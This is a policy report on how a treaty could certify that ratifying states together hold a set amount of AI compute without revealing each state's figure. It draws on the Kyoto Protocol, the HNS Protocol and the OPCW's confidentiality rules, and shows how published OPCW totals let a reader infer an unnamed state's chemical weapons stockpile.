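# Keeping national compute figures confidential while certifying an aggregate treaty threshold

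## How a treaty threshold is counted, and why compute figures are a problem

Governments could write an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) to take effect only once the states that have ratified it together hold a set amount of AI compute. AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. It is measured in chips, in chip-equivalents (other chips converted into an equivalent number of a standard chip) or in operations per second. This report calls the set amount a compute threshold. In much AI regulation, the phrase means a cut-off for the computing that goes into a single model, but here the threshold only determines when the agreement takes effect.

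Someone has to certify that the ratifying states have together reached the treaty's threshold. The simplest way is to ask each state for its figure, publish the figures and add them up, as earlier treaties with thresholds of this kind did. Compute is a harder case, because a state's figure may reveal the position of its firms and the capacity of its military. The problem is to certify a total that everyone can rely on while keeping some or all of the national figures confidential.

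### Ratification and entry into force

A state commits itself to a treaty by ratification, a formal act of consent that often needs a vote in parliament first. Signature alone is not usually enough. The government records its ratification by depositing a document, the instrument of ratification, with the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's papers. Acceptance, approval and accession have the same legal effect, and "ratification" can refer to all of them.

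A treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, which may be years after a state ratifies. Negotiators set the conditions for entry into force in the closing articles. The simplest condition is a minimum number of ratifications. But a plain count gives Monaco the same weight as the United States, and some treaties achieve little unless the large emitters, shipping nations or importers join. For those treaties, negotiators add a second condition that weights each ratification by a quantity such as the state's emissions, shipping tonnage or imports.

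Anyone can count instruments, but to weigh them the depositary also needs a figure for each state, from a source that the other states accept. Sometimes that source is a declaration, a state's formal report of its own holdings to the treaty's secretariat (the permanent staff of the treaty organisation). The negotiators decide who else may read the declaration, and in the two treaties below they let everyone read it.

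### Kyoto: one table, printed in advance

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Under Article 25, it would enter into force on the ninetieth day after two conditions were met (UNFCCC, 1997). At least 55 parties to the United Nations climate convention had to ratify it, and they had to include enough of the industrialised countries in the convention's Annex I to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

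The negotiators left almost nothing to measure later. They defined the 1990 total as the amount the Annex I countries had reported, on or before the day of adoption, in their first national communications under the parent convention. The secretariat put those figures in a one-page table at the end of the conference report. The table lists 34 countries and a total of 13,728,306 gigagrams, or about 13.7 billion tonnes. The United States accounts for 36.1 per cent, Russia for 17.4, Japan for 8.5, Germany for 7.4 and Monaco, with 71 gigagrams, for 0.0.

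The secretariat left emissions and removals from land use and forestry out of the base total because countries had reported them in different ways. Ukraine and Lithuania had emission targets under the Protocol but are not in the table because they had not submitted their communications by the deadline. So when Ukraine ratified in April 2004, it could count as one of the 55 parties but added nothing to the percentage.

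Anyone could follow the count using the table in UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005), which gives each listed country's percentage beside the date of its ratification. According to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, Russia became vital once President George W. Bush had withdrawn United States support in 2001. Without the United States, 63.9 per cent remained, which was enough to meet the threshold, but losing Russia as well would have left only 46.5 per cent, which was too little.

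United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* records that Russia deposited its instrument on 18 November 2004. The countries that had already ratified accounted for about 44 per cent of the 1990 emissions total, and Russia raised the share to about 62 per cent. The Protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005. Certifying the threshold required only a list of ratifications and a table of figures then seven years old, so nobody had to make a judgement.

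### The HNS Protocol: a fresh count every year

A second treaty met its threshold only in May 2026, and its clause is nearer to what a compute treaty would need. This International Maritime Organization (IMO) treaty covers hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) carried by sea, such as chemicals, acids, fertilisers and liquefied gases. The IMO is the United Nations agency for shipping. Under the treaty, shipowners bear strict liability for accidents, and a new HNS Fund will pay further compensation with money from the companies that receive such cargo in member states (IMO, 2026). The Fund has no other source of money, which presumably explains why the negotiators wanted member states to receive a minimum amount of cargo before the treaty took effect.

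Article 21 of IMO's *Protocol of 2010 to the International Convention on Liability and Compensation* (2010) sets two conditions for entry into force. At least twelve states must have consented, including four with at least 2 million units of gross tonnage each (a measure of ship size). The IMO Secretary-General must also have received information that the liable cargo receivers in those states took in at least 40 million tonnes during the preceding calendar year. Only cargo for the Fund's "general account" counts, meaning bulk solids and a broad class of other substances. Oil, liquefied natural gas and liquefied petroleum gas have separate accounts and do not count. The Protocol enters into force eighteen months after states have met both conditions.

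IMO takes ships' tonnage figures from a commercial data company, S&P Global, so states don't have to declare them. Only states can collect the cargo figures. Under the Protocol, the Secretary-General must refuse an instrument of ratification that arrives without the previous year's cargo totals. The state must then report by 31 May each year, and if it misses a report, it loses its standing as a contracting state until it submits the overdue figures. Article 28 requires the Secretary-General to send the figures to all states that have signed or acceded and to every IMO member, including those with no connection to the treaty.

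When states measure their figures again each year, the total can fall even as more states join. IMO's *2019 data on contributing cargo pursuant to article 28(2)(a)(ii)* (2021) lists five states with a total of 15,320,970 tonnes. IMO's *2020 data on contributing cargo pursuant to article 28(2)(a)(ii)* (2022) lists six states with a total of 14,656,355 tonnes. Kyoto's table of figures was fixed, so a new ratification could never have coincided with a lower total.

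On 14 April 2026 Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden deposited their instruments together, bringing the number of states to twelve. IMO's *Ratification by Germany, acceptance by the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2026) puts these four states' cargo for 2025 at 27,843,245 tonnes. The eight earlier members had received more than 22 million tonnes in 2024, so the combined total seemed well past 40 million. But the figures covered different years, so the count had to wait for the eight states' reports for 2025, which were due by the end of May, according to IMO's *Ratifications to 2010 HNS Convention* (2026).

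The last report arrived with two days to spare. IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026) dates the fulfilment to 29 May 2026 and prints a table of all twelve states, with a general-account total of 49,484,117 tonnes. The Protocol will enter into force on 29 November 2027. Finland has since joined, on 30 June 2026, and IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026) now lists thirteen contracting states. (The IOPC Funds are the existing compensation funds for oil spills, whose staff are setting up the new one.)

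The same page correctly calls the total "comfortably above" the threshold, but the table shows that removing either the Netherlands or Belgium would have put it below. Without the Netherlands' 11.5 million tonnes, the total falls to 38.0 million, and without Belgium's share it falls to 39.8 million. Slovakia reported zero in every column but was just as necessary, because a missing report would have led to Slovakia's suspension and left eleven states when the Protocol requires twelve.

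The counting continues after entry into force. Under Article 26, the Protocol lapses if the yearly general-account total drops below 30 million tonnes, though the member states' assembly can keep it in force for a limited time if the total stays above 25 million and the drop had an exceptional cause. A compute treaty with a similar minimum would need declarations for as long as it lasted.

### Which HNS figures stay with the firms

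This openness applies only at the level of the state. IMO's *Guidelines on reporting of HNS contributing cargo* (2013) sets out how companies' own figures are handled. Each company that physically receives enough cargo reports its quantity to an authority in its own country. Under the Protocol, the threshold is 20,000 tonnes a year for general-account cargo. The guidelines suggest 15,000 in the years before entry into force, so that governments can identify firms that may reach the threshold later. The authority adds up the reports and sends IMO the total for each account. Before entry into force, it need not name any receivers. The guidelines also advise states to consider rules that protect commercially sensitive information. In Belgium, the authority is the transport ministry, FPS Mobility and Transport, whose *The 2010 HNS Convention* asks receivers to submit a form with their quantities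 for 2024.

After entry into force, each state will also have to give the Director of the HNS Fund the name, address and quantities of every liable company, because the Fund has to invoice them. The oil spill funds already work this way. Member states report every contributing company and its tonnage to the Director, according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in 2023 reported in 2024* (2025). The table in IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024* (2026), however, has one line per country, starting with India at 246,178,681 tonnes (17.27 per cent of the total) and Japan at 9.95 per cent.

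So even these open regimes keep company figures confidential while publishing national ones. This protects a company only if several companies contribute to the national total. If a country has only one importer of a certain cargo, the published national figure is that importer's figure. This matters little for most bulk chemicals but would matter a good deal in a country where one cloud provider owns most of the AI chips.

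### The case for publication

The best argument for publishing every state's figure is that nobody then has to trust the secretariat. When IMO announced that the HNS states had passed 40 million tonnes, it published the twelve entries along with the total, so a sceptical government could check the sum itself. The entries do add up to 49,484,117 tonnes. Being able to check matters a lot when the announcement has legal effects. From a certain date, states owe each other obligations and companies become liable to pay, and a government that doesn't want those obligations has every reason to look for an error in the count. Publishing the entries lets it check whether the total was added up correctly.

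Publishing the figures also lets outsiders see when they change. IMO's April table showed that Belgium had received no liquefied petroleum gas in 2025, but the June table showed 2,658,283.6 tonnes. The revision did not affect the threshold, which excludes that account. It may only reflect a late form, though IMO printed no explanation. Anyone who compares the two circulars can see the change and ask Belgium about it. If only the secretariat had held the figures, outsiders would not have known about the revision.

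There is also a political benefit, because an undecided state can see how close the others are to the threshold and whether its own ratification would meet it, as Russia could in 2004. The other parties may not like this, since a state that knows it is indispensable can ask for something in return.

Publishing the entries cannot prove that they are true. HNS cargo figures start with companies' own reports, and the guidelines leave verification to national authorities. No international inspector goes to the port. If a government tried to inflate its total, readers of the table would catch it only if they had an independent estimate. For cargo they often have one, from port and trade statistics. An open count therefore lets anyone check the arithmetic, but it helps expose false entries only to the extent that outsiders already know roughly what the figures should be.

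### Why compute is different

No treaty with a compute threshold exists, so we can only reason by analogy. The analogy with Kyoto and HNS is weakest on the harm that disclosure could do. The 1990 carbon dioxide figures were years old when the secretariat tabulated them, and a rival government could learn almost nothing useful from the tonnage of fertiliser landed at Rotterdam. A compute figure describes what a country can do now, and may reveal both how its leading firms stand and what its armed forces could draw on. Compute figures are also harder for outsiders to check, because chips are small, companies can house them in ordinary-looking buildings or rent them across borders, and no long-standing public statistics on them compare with those for energy or trade. Publication would therefore be more valuable, since other governments have more reason to doubt the figure, but it is also less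 likely because governments have more reason to hide it.

### Five invented states

To compare the possible solutions, suppose five states, A to E, hold 600, 170, 90, 60 and 50 units of compute. A unit could be a hundred thousand chips of some standard type, but its size doesn't matter here. Their treaty enters into force when the ratifying states together hold at least 800 units. They ratify in the order C, E, D, B, A.

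| Order | State | Holding (units) | Running total | At least 800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 90 | 90 | No |
| 2 | E | 50 | 140 | No |
| 3 | D | 60 | 200 | No |
| 4 | B | 170 | 370 | No |
| 5 | A | 600 | 970 | Yes |

A's ratification crosses the threshold. The treaty cannot take effect without A, because the other four states together hold only 370 units. A and B cannot bring it into effect alone either, because together they hold only 770. The distribution is deliberately lopsided. A is in the position Russia held after 2001, and it also has the most to lose from revealing its figure.

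The threshold of 800 units is absolute, like the 40 million tonnes of the HNS Protocol. Kyoto's 55 per cent was a percentage, which can only be calculated from a total that includes states that have not ratified. Suppose the five states had agreed on 45 per cent of their combined compute instead. After the fourth ratification, the members hold 370 units. Whether that reaches 45 per cent depends on the holdings of A, which has not joined, has declared nothing and has no duty to do so. If the members estimate A's holdings at 400 units, their share is 48 per cent and the treaty is in force and binding on them. If they estimate 800, their share is 32 per cent and it is not.

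Kyoto avoided this problem because of its parent convention. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it had ratified the convention in 1992 and reported its emissions under it, so the denominator was complete before anyone had to decide about Kyoto. Compute has no parent convention, so negotiators who wanted a percentage would have to get declarations from states that might never join, or agree on a third party's estimate, much as the IMO relies on S&P Global for ships.

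An absolute threshold avoids the difficulty and is simpler where figures are sensitive, since only states that choose to ratify have to declare anything. However, it can become outdated before the treaty enters into force. The HNS Protocol took sixteen years from adoption to meet its conditions, and Kyoto took nearly seven. Stocks of AI chips grow far faster than cargo does, so a threshold of 800 units might be most of the world's compute when negotiators choose it but a small share by the last ratification. Negotiators could let the threshold rise by a formula, or review it every year or two. Counting each state's holdings as of a base year, as Kyoto did with emissions, would spare states a yearly declaration, but the figures would soon misrepresent how compute is distributed among them.

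### The arrangements on offer

Full publication is the most open of the possible arrangements. The table below shows what each would mean for A, whose 600 units are the most sensitive figure in the example.

| Arrangement | Who learns that A holds 600 | What everyone else learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | All five holdings and the sum of 970 |
| Sharing among parties | The secretariat and the other ratifying states | That the states have reached 800 |
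| Secretariat-only access | Named treaty staff, and no other state | That the states have reached 800 |
| Bands | Nobody outside A, if A reports only a range | A range for each state, such as 100 to 250 for B |
| Aggregate | The secretariat, which does the adding | The sum of 970, without its parts |
| Cryptographic certification | Nobody outside A | That the declared figures add up to at least 800 |

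Cryptographic certification is the least familiar of these. Each state would first publish a commitment, a cryptographic seal that hides its number and prevents the state from changing it later. The states would then use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result from their secret inputs without showing those inputs to one another. The result would show only whether the sum is at least 800.

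An entry of "nobody" in the middle column covers only what the arrangement itself discloses. Someone who already knows some of the figures may be able to work out another by subtracting them from a published total. Negotiators can also combine the arrangements. For example, treaty staff might hold the exact figures while the other parties see bands and the public sees only the total. A state that would refuse to show its figure of 600 to its rivals might agree to show it to four named officials in a locked room.

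## The Chemical Weapons Convention: who may see a state's declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, is an obvious place to look for a precedent. Its members declare their stockpiles, their weapons factories and much of their civilian chemical industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. The Convention took effect in April 1997 and had 193 members at the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025). A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General receives the declarations and inspects the sites. The members make decisions together in the Conference of the States Parties or through a smaller Executive Council.

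The Convention keeps a state's declaration from the public but gives every other member a right to see it, so it is not an example of a treaty that limits access to the secretariat. Even so, many of the rules in its separate annex on confidentiality would suit a compute treaty.

### What the Confidentiality Annex requires

Under paragraph 1 of the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs for its work, and it must specify as precisely as possible what a state has to provide. This is a simple protection, since nobody can leak a figure that the secretariat never collected. In the five-state example, the secretariat would need the number 600 from A but not a list of A's data centres and their owners, at least until someone wanted to check the number.

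A state can designate any information it provides about itself as confidential without having to persuade the secretariat that disclosure would do harm. The Director-General can also treat information as confidential if its disclosure could damage the state or the working of the Convention. States have the final say on both the level of classification and the method of delivery, according to OPCW (2008), a handbook supplement for national officials. The OPCW asks them not to use email, post, couriers or fax. A diplomat makes an appointment, brings the document to headquarters and hands it over in front of two staff members, who check the diplomat's identity card. The OPCW now also has a secure electronic channel, which it reports had 126 active users from 66 member states by the end of 2024.

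Inside the secretariat, staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Each post's written description specifies what its holder may see. Every employee signs an individual secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. A separate paragraph of the Annex forbids staff to disclose confidential information even after they leave, with no time limit. The secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before an employee is cleared to see that state's confidential information. This gives the state time to object, though the Annex gives it no express veto.

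Under the OPCW's revised Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017), the secretariat keeps a register of the staff who regularly handle each state's information and records each time someone consults a confidential document. Nobody gets access by rank alone, and a senior official must authorise each reader of the most sensitive material in writing.

The Annex also bars the OPCW from publishing what it learns, with a few exceptions. It can release general information about how the Convention is working if the Conference or the Executive Council decides to, and any information with the express consent of the state concerned. It can release classified information only through procedures that the Conference has approved.

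### Every other member receives the declarations

Paragraph 2(b) of the Annex requires the OPCW to routinely provide member states with the data they need to be assured that the others are complying, although the preceding provisions seem to limit access to the secretariat. This data includes the documents a state would most want to protect, namely its initial and annual declarations under Articles III to VI of the Convention, which cover chemical weapons, the factories that made them and civilian chemical plants.

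A high classification makes no difference. The Policy on Confidentiality has three levels, and a state may place its declarations at any of them.

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Do other members receive declarations at this level? |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the Convention, or to a state, firm or citizen | Yes |
| OPCW Protected | May cause them substantial damage | Yes |
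| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause them serious damage, for example to national security or commercial secrecy | Yes |

A document's classification level determines how carefully people must store and carry it, not who may read it. For declarations, the OPCW policy gives every member state "an unquestionable need to know". Classifying a declaration does not allow a state to stop the secretariat from passing it on.

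If a compute treaty copied the Annex word for word, A could mark its 600 units Highly Protected and deliver the figure to the secretariat by hand, but B, C, D and E would each still receive it. In a treaty with 193 members, 192 other governments would receive it. Each recipient would have to protect the figure at least as well as its own comparable secrets and, on request, tell the Director-General how it was doing so. The Convention also requires recipients to use such information only in connection with their rights and obligations under it. But A is mostly worried about how the governments themselves would use the figure. B's defence ministry could keep it secure and still use it for planning, and inspectors could not detect this.

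### Why the negotiators shared the declarations

*The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes the negotiations as they stood about a year before they ended. Chemical companies feared for their trade secrets, while some developing countries and a growing number of US officials worried that inspections would expose military secrets. France had proposed a confidentiality annex in 1989, and by 1991 a draft system classified information by who could receive it. Some information could be released to the public, some could go only to member states, some would stay with the Technical Secretariat, and some could never leave the inspected plant.

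The category limited to the secretariat was secretariat-only access, although the draft may have meant it mainly for the results of inspections. The negotiators also had a working example in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. As Greco notes, its model safeguards agreement forbids it to communicate what it learns "to any State, organization or person". (The agreement makes an exception for the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which some member states sit.)

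The Convention adopted neither idea for declarations, because the wording of paragraph 2(b) is about assuring states of each other's compliance. The Convention asks each member to give up a weapon for good, and a state that has destroyed its own stockpile is in danger if a neighbour has secretly kept one. That state is unlikely to accept an official's word that the neighbour's declaration is in order. It will want to read the declaration and compare it with its own intelligence. Greco thought the IAEA's experience also favoured openness. Few cases of misconduct by IAEA staff had been alleged, none very significant, but calls for the agency to tell the public more were growing.

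Declarations are sometimes wrong. The OPCW reports that Syria, under its former government, amended its initial declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six chemical agents. Of the 26 problems the secretariat had raised since 2014, 19 were still unresolved at the end of 2024. Civilian declarations also contain errors. For 2023, member states declared 807 transfers of controlled chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them showed discrepancies.

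In both cases, however, the secretariat followed up the errors. A special team in The Hague pressed Syria about the gaps, and the secretariat is still working through the trade discrepancies with the states concerned. This is good evidence that someone has to check declarations, but weaker evidence that every government has to see them.

### Whether the reason holds for a one-off count

Before a treaty takes effect, it doesn't require the ratifying states to limit or report on AI development, so there is little compliance to judge. The states need to know whether the total has reached 800 units, and they can learn that from a certificate without seeing the figures behind it.

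They do have an interest in whether those figures are true. Suppose A declares 600 units but holds only 400. The declared total is 970, so the treaty takes effect, even though the real total of 770 does not meet the condition. B, C, D and E would then be bound by obligations they had agreed to accept only if the treaty covered more of the world's compute. If A instead holds 600 but declares 400 to hide its strength, the other four wait for a treaty that should already bind all five. In both cases, they need someone to have checked A's figure.

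The secretariat could check the figure. Sharing it would let four national intelligence services check it too, and they may well be better at this than a small international office. That is a reason to share the figure, but a weaker one than for chemical weapons, because a wrong figure could bring a treaty into force too early or too late but would not leave a disarmed state facing a hidden arsenal.

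Sharing compute figures would also do more harm than sharing chemical weapons declarations. A state that declares chemical weapons has to destroy them, so its rivals learn about weapons it will soon no longer have. The last declared stockpile had been destroyed by July 2023. A's chips would keep running after it declared them, so the figure would still describe what A could do. Civilian chemical plants are a closer comparison because they keep operating after governments declare them. At the end of 2024 there were 5,502 declarable plants and other facilities in 80 states, and governments report production at some of them only in ranges.

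The argument for sharing declarations applies again if the treaty goes on to limit how much compute members hold, or lapses when their total falls too low, as the HNS Protocol does. Members would then have something to verify every year, and they would probably ask for a clause like paragraph 2(b). Negotiators could have the secretariat keep the figures from the initial count confidential permanently, and write a separate article on who sees later declarations. Before ratifying, A would want to read that article, because it might otherwise give its figure to four officials one year and to every other member the next.

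### Release outside the membership

The OPCW policy distinguishes between passing information to member states and releasing it to anyone else. The Director-General can publish general information about the Convention's implementation if it contains nothing specific to any member. A certificate that the ratifying states had together reached 800 units would presumably qualify.

According to the OPCW, its secretariat needs a state's consent before it publishes anything that state has provided, even unclassified material. In 2024 the secretariat introduced the label "OPCW Official" for unclassified material, as Deputy Director-General Melono (2024) explained in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*. Eight states have declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW's public reports still withhold the name of one at its own request, calling it only "a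 State Party".

The OPCW can release confidential information to an outside body that needs it if the information is about a particular state and that state agrees. Otherwise the Conference or the Executive Council has to decide. The Director-General drafts a proposal, must seek the state's written consent, and can attach conditions, for example that the recipient destroy the document after a set period or see it only on a screen during a meeting. Under a 2018 Conference decision, the OPCW already shares information with a United Nations body that investigates crimes in Syria.

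Under the policy, a state must not refuse consent in order to escape its obligations, but the text does not specify what happens if it does. This ambiguity may be useful for chemical weapons, because it stops a violator from blocking an investigation. State A would probably not accept it for a compute figure, because other governments might be able to vote to send the figure somewhere A did not choose.

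### What a state can do once its figure is out

If A's figure appears in a newspaper, A can allege a breach under the OPCW's rules, and the Director-General must then promptly open an investigation. The Director-General must also investigate without a complaint if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules. After a preliminary review, the Director-General can suspend a suspected employee or cut off that person's access while investigators interview staff and collect documents. A receives a progress report if the investigation takes more than three months, and the full findings when it ends. Other members can ask for a version without the confidential details.

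Staff who broke the rules face disciplinary measures. If they have already left, the Director-General can issue a written censure, bar them from working for the OPCW again or withdraw financial entitlements, such as those from its provident fund. Only a national court can impose a more serious penalty, and international officials normally have immunity from national courts for what they did in their jobs. The Director-General can waive this immunity only if the breach was serious, it caused damage and the investigation has established who was responsible.

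Some state must then have a law under which it can prosecute. The *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995), from the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, listed this as an open question, and the policy still lets each state decide whether its courts have jurisdiction. If the culprit lives in a country outside the Convention, the OPCW can only encourage that country to act.

All of this depends on identifying the leaker. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former inspectors had broken the rules, but investigators could not establish who had put the leaked document online. The more people who lawfully hold a figure, the harder the search becomes. If four officials have seen A's figure of 600 units and the secretariat has recorded each occasion, investigators have a short list of suspects. If 192 governments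 have copies, investigators have almost no chance of finding the source, and they cannot compel any of those governments to hand over its files.

A dispute that involves both a state and the organisation can go to the Confidentiality Commission. The commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, who serve in a personal capacity. It tries mediation first and, if that fails, writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can give a binding ruling only in a dispute between two member states that have both agreed to accept one.

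The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission has existed since 1997, but as of May 2016 nobody had brought it a case (OPCW, 2016). In 2024 it was still practising on invented cases, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which serves as its registry. The lack of cases could mean either that confidentiality has held up well or that injured states did not think a non-binding report was worth the publicity.

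A cannot expect compensation from the OPCW either. Under paragraph 22 of the Annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, a rule that was already in the draft Greco described in 1991. The 1995 expert group had compensation on its agenda, but no delegation proposed anything, and the group sent the question back for further study. The policy still sets no rules on compensation and leaves the matter to separate agreements between the organisation and its members.

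After a leak, A can learn what happened and may see someone punished, but its rivals still know that it holds 600 units. Making the secretariat liable would be of limited help, because international organisations are funded mostly by their members, and A, as the largest holder of compute, would probably pay a large part of its own compensation. A therefore has to be protected before any leak, by rules that limit how many people see the figure.

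### What a compute annex could copy

Negotiators could adopt most of the staff rules almost unchanged. The limit on what the secretariat can ask for, the state's right to designate its own information, the written record of access and the secrecy agreements would work for compute. Even the five-year term fits reasonably well, because a five-year-old total would reveal little about a state's current position. The 30 days' notice would also be useful, but State A might want to turn it into a veto to keep a rival's nationals away from its figure. That would be risky with four officials and five states, because a few vetoes could leave nobody to do the count.

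Under paragraph 2(e), documents that inspectors need only for a specific facility can stay there under lock and key. A compute treaty could also borrow this rule for the evidence behind a declaration, such as purchase records and electricity bills. State A would keep the papers at home, and the named officials would travel there to read them and take away only their conclusion. This would make it easier to check A's figure without building a file on A's firms in a foreign capital.

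Negotiators would have to remove paragraph 2(b). They could replace it with a rule that the secretariat tells member states only whether the combined declared holdings of the ratifying states have reached the threshold. They would also need to rewrite the rules on release so that members could not vote to release a state's figure without its consent.

Some protections would be ineffective for national compute figures because there are so few of them. Under the Annex, the secretariat should store information, where it can, in a form that does not directly identify the facility it came from. This makes sense with thousands of chemical plants, but in a list of 600, 170, 90, 60 and 50, anyone could tell which figure was A's, even with the names removed, because everyone already knows that A has the most chips.

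### Secrecy rules before the treaty takes effect

The most difficult change concerns timing. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification. Counting ratifications required no declarations, and members owed their first declarations only once the treaty was in force. By then there was a secretariat and a Director-General, with a legal duty to protect what they received. A compute threshold reverses this order, because states have to declare their holdings before anyone can establish whether the treaty takes effect, but the secretariat and its secrecy rules would normally not exist until it has. A state would hand over its most sensitive figure with no binding rules to protect it.

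The HNS Protocol also needed national figures in advance. It could rely on the IMO, which already existed and needed no secrecy rules for the figures because they were public.

The OPCW's history offers a partial precedent. States began signing the Convention in January 1993, and a Preparatory Commission worked in The Hague until the Convention took effect. The Commission asked its expert group on confidentiality, led by Antony Taubman of Australia, to write rules for the future organisation. The group finished a combined draft of the policy in June 1995 and recommended that the Commission also apply the rules to its own work straight away, with any necessary changes. The Commission agreed in July 1995, 21 months before the Convention took effect. The first Conference of the States Parties adopted the policy in May 1997.

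This shows that governments can agree on detailed secrecy rules and start using them before a treaty is in force, but it is not evidence that such rules can protect a valuable secret, because the Preparatory Commission never had to hold the declarations. Important parts of the system were also missing, since signatory states were not yet bound by the Convention's duty to protect confidential information and the Confidentiality Commission did not exist.

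A preparatory body for a compute treaty would therefore need, in addition to a policy, staff who had already signed secrecy agreements and an agreement with its host country that protected its papers from local courts and police. The states would also have to accept binding duties before the treaty enters into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, clauses on entry into force and on the depositary's functions apply as soon as negotiators adopt the text, and states can agree to apply other parts provisionally. Negotiators could put the confidentiality rules among the provisions that apply early, or in a short separate agreement that binds each state when it signs.

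If A never ratifies, the treaty cannot take effect, and the preparatory body will have no use for the figures the other four states have declared for their holdings. The rules should set a date on which the body destroys those figures or returns them.

Even if the treaty succeeds, the states that ratify early are exposed the longest. In the example, C ratifies first and would have its 90 units on file throughout the wait, while A would submit its figure just before the certificate is issued. Negotiators could shorten the wait by asking for declarations only when enough states have ratified to make 800 units plausible. States could also deposit their instruments together, as four did for the HNS Protocol.

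## How published totals exposed an unnamed state's chemical stockpile

If a treaty's staff publish a total along with most of the figures in it, a reader can subtract the known figures to find what is missing. Secrecy rules like those in the Confidentiality Annex control which documents the staff may hand over, but they give less protection against this kind of inference, called residual disclosure. The OPCW's public reports contain a clear example.

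The reports call one state only "A State Party", and the OPCW treats its name as "highly protected information". The reports also omit the state's tonnage, but anyone who compares them can work out that it declared about 600 tonnes of the most tightly controlled class of chemical weapons, with an error of about 1 per cent.

### Subtracting Russia and the United States

The OPCW's Category 1 covers weapons based on the chemicals in the Convention's Schedule 1, such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard. It accounts for nearly all the declared tonnage. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2008* (2010) and *Summary of Verification Activities in 2009* (2010) each give the total that states had destroyed by the end of the year it covers, to the nearest kilogram, with separate figures for Russia and the United States.

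| Category 1 weapons destroyed (tonnes) | By end of 2008 | By end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 29,548.124 | 39,244.629 |
| Russia | 11,946.102 | 18,320.501 |
| United States | 15,949.481 | 19,256.036 |
| Remainder | 1,652.541 | 1,668.092 |

The remainder belongs to India, Albania and the unnamed state, because Libya and Iraq, the only other states with declared stockpiles at the time, had not destroyed any Category 1 weapons.

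Albania's share can be worked out from two OPCW reports. The annual report for 2007 lists Albania's whole stockpile as 16.678 tonnes, including some Category 2 weapons (those based on other chemicals). According to the *Summary of Verification Activities in 2007* (2009), states destroyed 1.339 tonnes of Category 2 weapons that year, almost certainly all of it Albania's. That leaves 15.339 tonnes in Category 1.

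The OPCW gives only percentages for India. By the end of 2008, India had destroyed 98.52 per cent of its Category 1 weapons, and Albania and the unnamed state had nothing left to destroy. India finished on 16 March 2009, so the whole increase in the remainder during 2009, 15.551 tonnes, must be India's last 1.48 per cent. Dividing 15.551 by 0.0148 gives about 1,051 tonnes for India's full stockpile. Because the OPCW rounded the percentage, the true figure could be anywhere between 1,047 and 1,054 tonnes.

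By the end of 2009 all three states had destroyed everything they had declared, so the remainder of 1,668.092 tonnes was the sum of their stockpiles. Subtracting Albania's 15.339 tonnes and India's 1,047 to 1,054 leaves between 598 and 606 tonnes for the unnamed state.

This assumes that India did not amend its declaration in 2009. The six states' declared total fell by 121 tonnes that year, but Russia's percentages suggest that the change was Russia's. The 2007 percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so they give a wider range for the unnamed state, 593 to 617 tonnes. *India Chemical Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, reports that India declared 1,044 tons of sulfur mustard in 1997. *India and its Obligations*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, gives the same number in metric tons. That is slightly below the range calculated earlier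 for India, perhaps because of rounding or a later amendment, and it would put the unnamed state at 609 tonnes.

The OPCW issued the summaries for 2008 and 2009 on the same day, 24 September 2010, and wrote in each that it "does not contain any confidential information". That was a fair description of each summary on its own. A reader with only the 2008 summary could not have separated the unnamed state's tonnage from India's without an outside figure. The 2009 summary gave readers a second equation, so they could solve for both tonnages.

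### What else the figures gave away

The reports also contain clues to the kind of weapons the unnamed state had. The remainder grew by 78.9 tonnes during 2008, and India's percentages imply that between 52 and 64 tonnes of this was Indian, so the unnamed state destroyed roughly 15 to 27 tonnes in its final year. The OPCW also records that states destroyed 22.0 tonnes of binary components in 2008, which are chemicals that become toxic when mixed. India had declared sulfur mustard, which is not binary. The American plant for destroying binary weapons was listed as operating in 2007 but is missing from the 2008 list. The unnamed state's last weapons were therefore probably binary, though the reports do not prove it.

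The state's identity was never much of a secret. Forman and Kelle, who had both worked at the OPCW, write in *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* (2022) that "A State Party" is widely understood to be South Korea. IDSA's *India Finishes Destruction of its CW Arsenal* names South Korea as one of the two countries that finished destroying their stockpiles before India. But the OPCW annual report for 2009 still used the label "A State Party".

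Outsiders knew less about the stockpile's size. Forman and Kelle cite an estimate of 3,126 tonnes for South Korea. If South Korea is the unnamed state, its declared stockpile must have been smaller, because the OPCW's totals show that India, Albania and the unnamed state had only 1,668 tonnes between them and that the unnamed state declared nothing in Category 2. The estimate may have counted something else, such as the weight of the munitions. Even so, a careful reader of the OPCW's tables could have reached a better number than the one in the specialist literature.

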